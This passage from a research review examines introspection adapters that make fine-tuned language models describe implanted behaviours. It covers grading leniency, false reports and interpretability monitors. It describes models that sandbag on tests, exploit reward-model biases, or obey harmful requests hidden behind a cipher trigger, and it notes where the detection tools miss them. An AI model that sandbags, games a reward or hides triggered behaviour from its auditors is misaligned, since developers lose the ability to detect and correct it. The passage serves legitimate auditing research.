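where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A mixture of two copies tends to show some of both behaviours, so a language model combines their two descriptions into one correct answer for the mixture.

This reduces memorization. An adapter trained on 520 ordinary copies had seen each one about 18 times after 300 training steps, and its results on AuditBench then stopped improving. When three quarters of the training cases were mixtures, the adapter kept improving. Its best accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. For the hardest group of AuditBench models, the gain was only 0.36 percentage points. Averaging also can't produce a behaviour that neither copy had.

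Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each model they inspect, using its fine-tuning data, after giving up on a single adapter for every model. They record the model's internal activity on that data and on ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as a direction representing what the model has learned. One part of the loss trains the adapter to push the model's activity in this direction while it answers general questions about itself. That alone might make a model that habitually switches to French answer in French, much as Gemma's replies had demonstrated flattery but failed to define it, so another part of the loss keeps the model describing the behaviour in English.

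With the adapter attached, models correctly reported all seven of the implanted behaviours tested. The method has a drawback, because an outside inspector may not have the fine-tuning data, and a developer who has it could simply read it. But a model can learn something broader than its data. One of the models was trained on recipes, with a poisonous ingredient added to the fish recipes, and it went on to give other harmful advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. With the adapter, it described getting excited about "adding a dash of danger to my replies", a description broader than fish recipes.

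Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked whether the reports merely summarised the data. They trained adapters for five versions of the French-switching model, saved at different points in its fine-tuning. All five adapters used the same data, but the two earliest versions of the model had hardly acquired the habit. For those two, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report, compared with more than half for the later versions, which had mostly or fully acquired it. The reports therefore seem to depend on the behaviour the model acquired, not just the behaviour the data was meant to teach.

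### What counts as a correct report

In the main results of all four studies, a language model decided whether a report was correct. The studies defined success so differently that their figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | What counted as a success | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Naming the hidden topic, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.76 | 1.21 without the adapter |
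| Shenoy and colleagues | At least one of an investigator's ten guesses is right | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | At least one of five answers to a question is right | 66% | 39% with an introspection adapter |
| Boëlle and colleagues | A single answer is right | About 20% | About 15% without averaging |

Counting the best of five answers makes a large difference. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one in five would be right

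1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of the time. An average of 66% could therefore mean that most answers were wrong, and someone reading all five would still have to work out which to believe. "Detected" is also a generous word for the weakest results. For every behaviour, more than 10% of the questions produced a success, but Kutsyk and Zieliński promise no more than that.

The grader can also be lenient. Shenoy and colleagues instructed theirs to accept "I have issues with response length" from a model that writes answers that are too long. This report would give an investigator a useful lead, but a developer couldn't tell from it whether the answers were too long or too short. The grader was also instructed to accept a report of constantly mentioning animal welfare from a model that actually withheld information from people who might harm animals, although the two habits need very different corrections.

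Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their grader's decisions with those of six independent raters. The raters mostly agreed with the grader about which method did better on each behaviour, but were much stricter about whether a report described a general tendency or only repeated examples from the training data. For one model, the grader had counted 420 of 500 answers as general reports that the model says false things. Across the models tested for this, the raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the grader had called general.

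None of these studies fed the descriptions back to the model, as plug-in evaluation does, or had a person read a description and decide whether to accept the model. Their results roughly indicate how often a report shows the mistake, but not how often a human teacher would notice it.

### False reports

An adapter can also produce false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to models without any of the behaviours it had been trained on, it often reported one of those behaviours anyway. Every copy used in training had a behaviour to report, so training did little to teach the adapter that a model might have none. The researchers suggest finding a way for it to abstain.

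Kutsyk and Zieliński tested for false reports on their seven behaviours and a control model with nothing hidden. With an introspection adapter, 59% of all answers confidently described a behaviour that the model did not have. With their own adapters, 29% did. The rate fell by half according to the grader, but by only about a quarter to two fifths according to the raters' labels. For two of the behaviours, at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers were false reports. A developer who read a hundred such answers could easily mistake their consistency for reliability.

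Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on certain tests to hide how capable they are. In an earlier contest, ten other detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the two models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

This difference is promising, but a single report is weak evidence. Suppose one model in ten sandbags, and an inspector asks each of 1,000 models one question. About 33 of the 100 sandbaggers would claim to sandbag, but so would about 142 of the 900 others, so only 19% of the claims would come from sandbaggers. Asking more questions would help if the inspector knew how often ordinary models make such claims, but Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model of this size to compare with. They also warn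 that the adapter may have reacted to something else that the two models shared with the sandbagging copies it was trained on.

An inspector can treat a report as a hypothesis to test, but false details make testing harder. Reports from both kinds of adapter often named the right behaviour but gave a made-up trigger. For example, a model that switched to French after a special marker might report that it did so "when the user greets me in Spanish". An inspector who tried a Spanish greeting might see nothing unusual and wrongly dismiss the report, even though it was right about the switch to French.

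Specific questions may be easier for a model to answer than open ones. In a separate experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behaviour, and it answered with more than 90% accuracy. Such questions would suit a developer who already suspects a fault. As with the hospital tag on X-rays, however, someone has to think of the fault before they can ask about it.

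### Behaviours unlike those in training

An adapter's success can depend on details that look trivial to a person. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and on one that switched to French entirely. It succeeded on every question for the first model and on none for the second. The phrase-inserting model may have been among those used to train the adapter, which would explain part of the difference. But when Kutsyk and Zieliński taught the same phrase-inserting habit with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter's success fell from 100% to 10%. A developer would have had no obvious reason to expect a worse report.

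More variety in training helps most with behaviours similar to those in the training data. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on one to seven categories of behaviour. For new behaviours drawn from all seven categories, the share of correct answers rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one to 10.0% with five and then levelled off.

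In some very different cases, the adapter's reports were partly right but left out important details. Nine models had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally otherwise. Another language model condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses, and at least one guess was right 57.8% of the time. The reports described the harmful compliance but never mentioned the cipher. A developer who didn't know about the cipher and tested the model with ordinary harmful requests would see it refuse.

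Another model had learned 52 habits that served a single aim: to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter, compared with two without it, but it never reported the aim. A developer could correct the 16 habits one by one and still have a model that looks for new ways to exploit those biases.

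Most of these behaviours were also deliberate, but fine-tuning often has unintended side effects. For example, training on ordinary customer-service conversations can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They tested each model and its original version on 1,523 safety-related prompts, and a language model scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request. They used the difference between the two versions to determine what the fine-tuned model should report about itself, for example that it had become riskier on questions about hacking.

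Their adapter receives the original model's internal signals and the changes made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. On average it did better than a standard adapter, including on models and safety categories it had not been trained on. This is closer to what a developer needs, although the categories still come from a list that people wrote in advance. Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested only models that had learned from example answers, not by reinforcement learning, and Boëlle and colleagues expect the change to reinforcement learning to remain difficult.

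### Reports about an earlier version of the model

A simpler idea is to train a model directly on facts about itself. Blandfort and Pawar tried this by fine-tuning four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved.

Suppose a model gives way to 40% of users who push back, and its developer trains it to report that figure. If the training also lowers the rate to 25%, the report is out of date as soon as training ends. Retraining the model to report 25% could shift the rate again. The developer therefore has to measure the model's behaviour after training and compare the report with the new figures. The improvement in self-reporting also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

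Adapters avoid part of this problem because the model's own weights stay frozen and the developer can remove the adapter afterwards. The report then describes the model without the adapter, which is the version people will use, but the model produces that report with the adapter attached.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a similar arrangement in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They keep one model fixed and train an explainer, either a copy of that model or a different one, to answer questions about it. In one test, the fixed model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. When the fixed model was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of it was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama model of similar size and 8.9%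 for Qwen3-8B without the training.

A copy can therefore have an advantage in explaining the model it was copied from, which Blandfort and Pawar did not find when they simply asked models about themselves. The tasks also differ, since Li and colleagues asked what one part of one prompt does, while a habit shows only over many prompts. Li and colleagues' explainer describes the fixed original, so it may keep describing the old version if the developer later updates that model.

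Introspection adapters also depend on the base model they were trained on, and are best at reporting how a fine-tuned model differs from it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours from AuditBench. Models reported the behaviours correctly in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning added them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had them. Adapters are therefore less likely to reveal a fault that the base model already has, even though every fine-tuned copy may inherit it.

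### Using reports alongside other checks

Li and colleagues warn that if models' reports become more faithful, developers might rely on them too heavily for oversight, and users might trust a model more than it deserves because it explains itself well. They argue that in high-stakes uses, people must always check a model's reports with more rigorous methods, such as changing an input and measuring the effect.

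Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, takes a similar position on related tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, so a person who reads only its output may miss more.

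The team has had some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors that watch its models at work. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. One advantage of these monitors over asking a model about its habits is that they can examine it when a hidden trigger appears, even if nobody knows what the trigger is. But they can't warn a developer about a behaviour before it first occurs, which is the purpose of a self-report.
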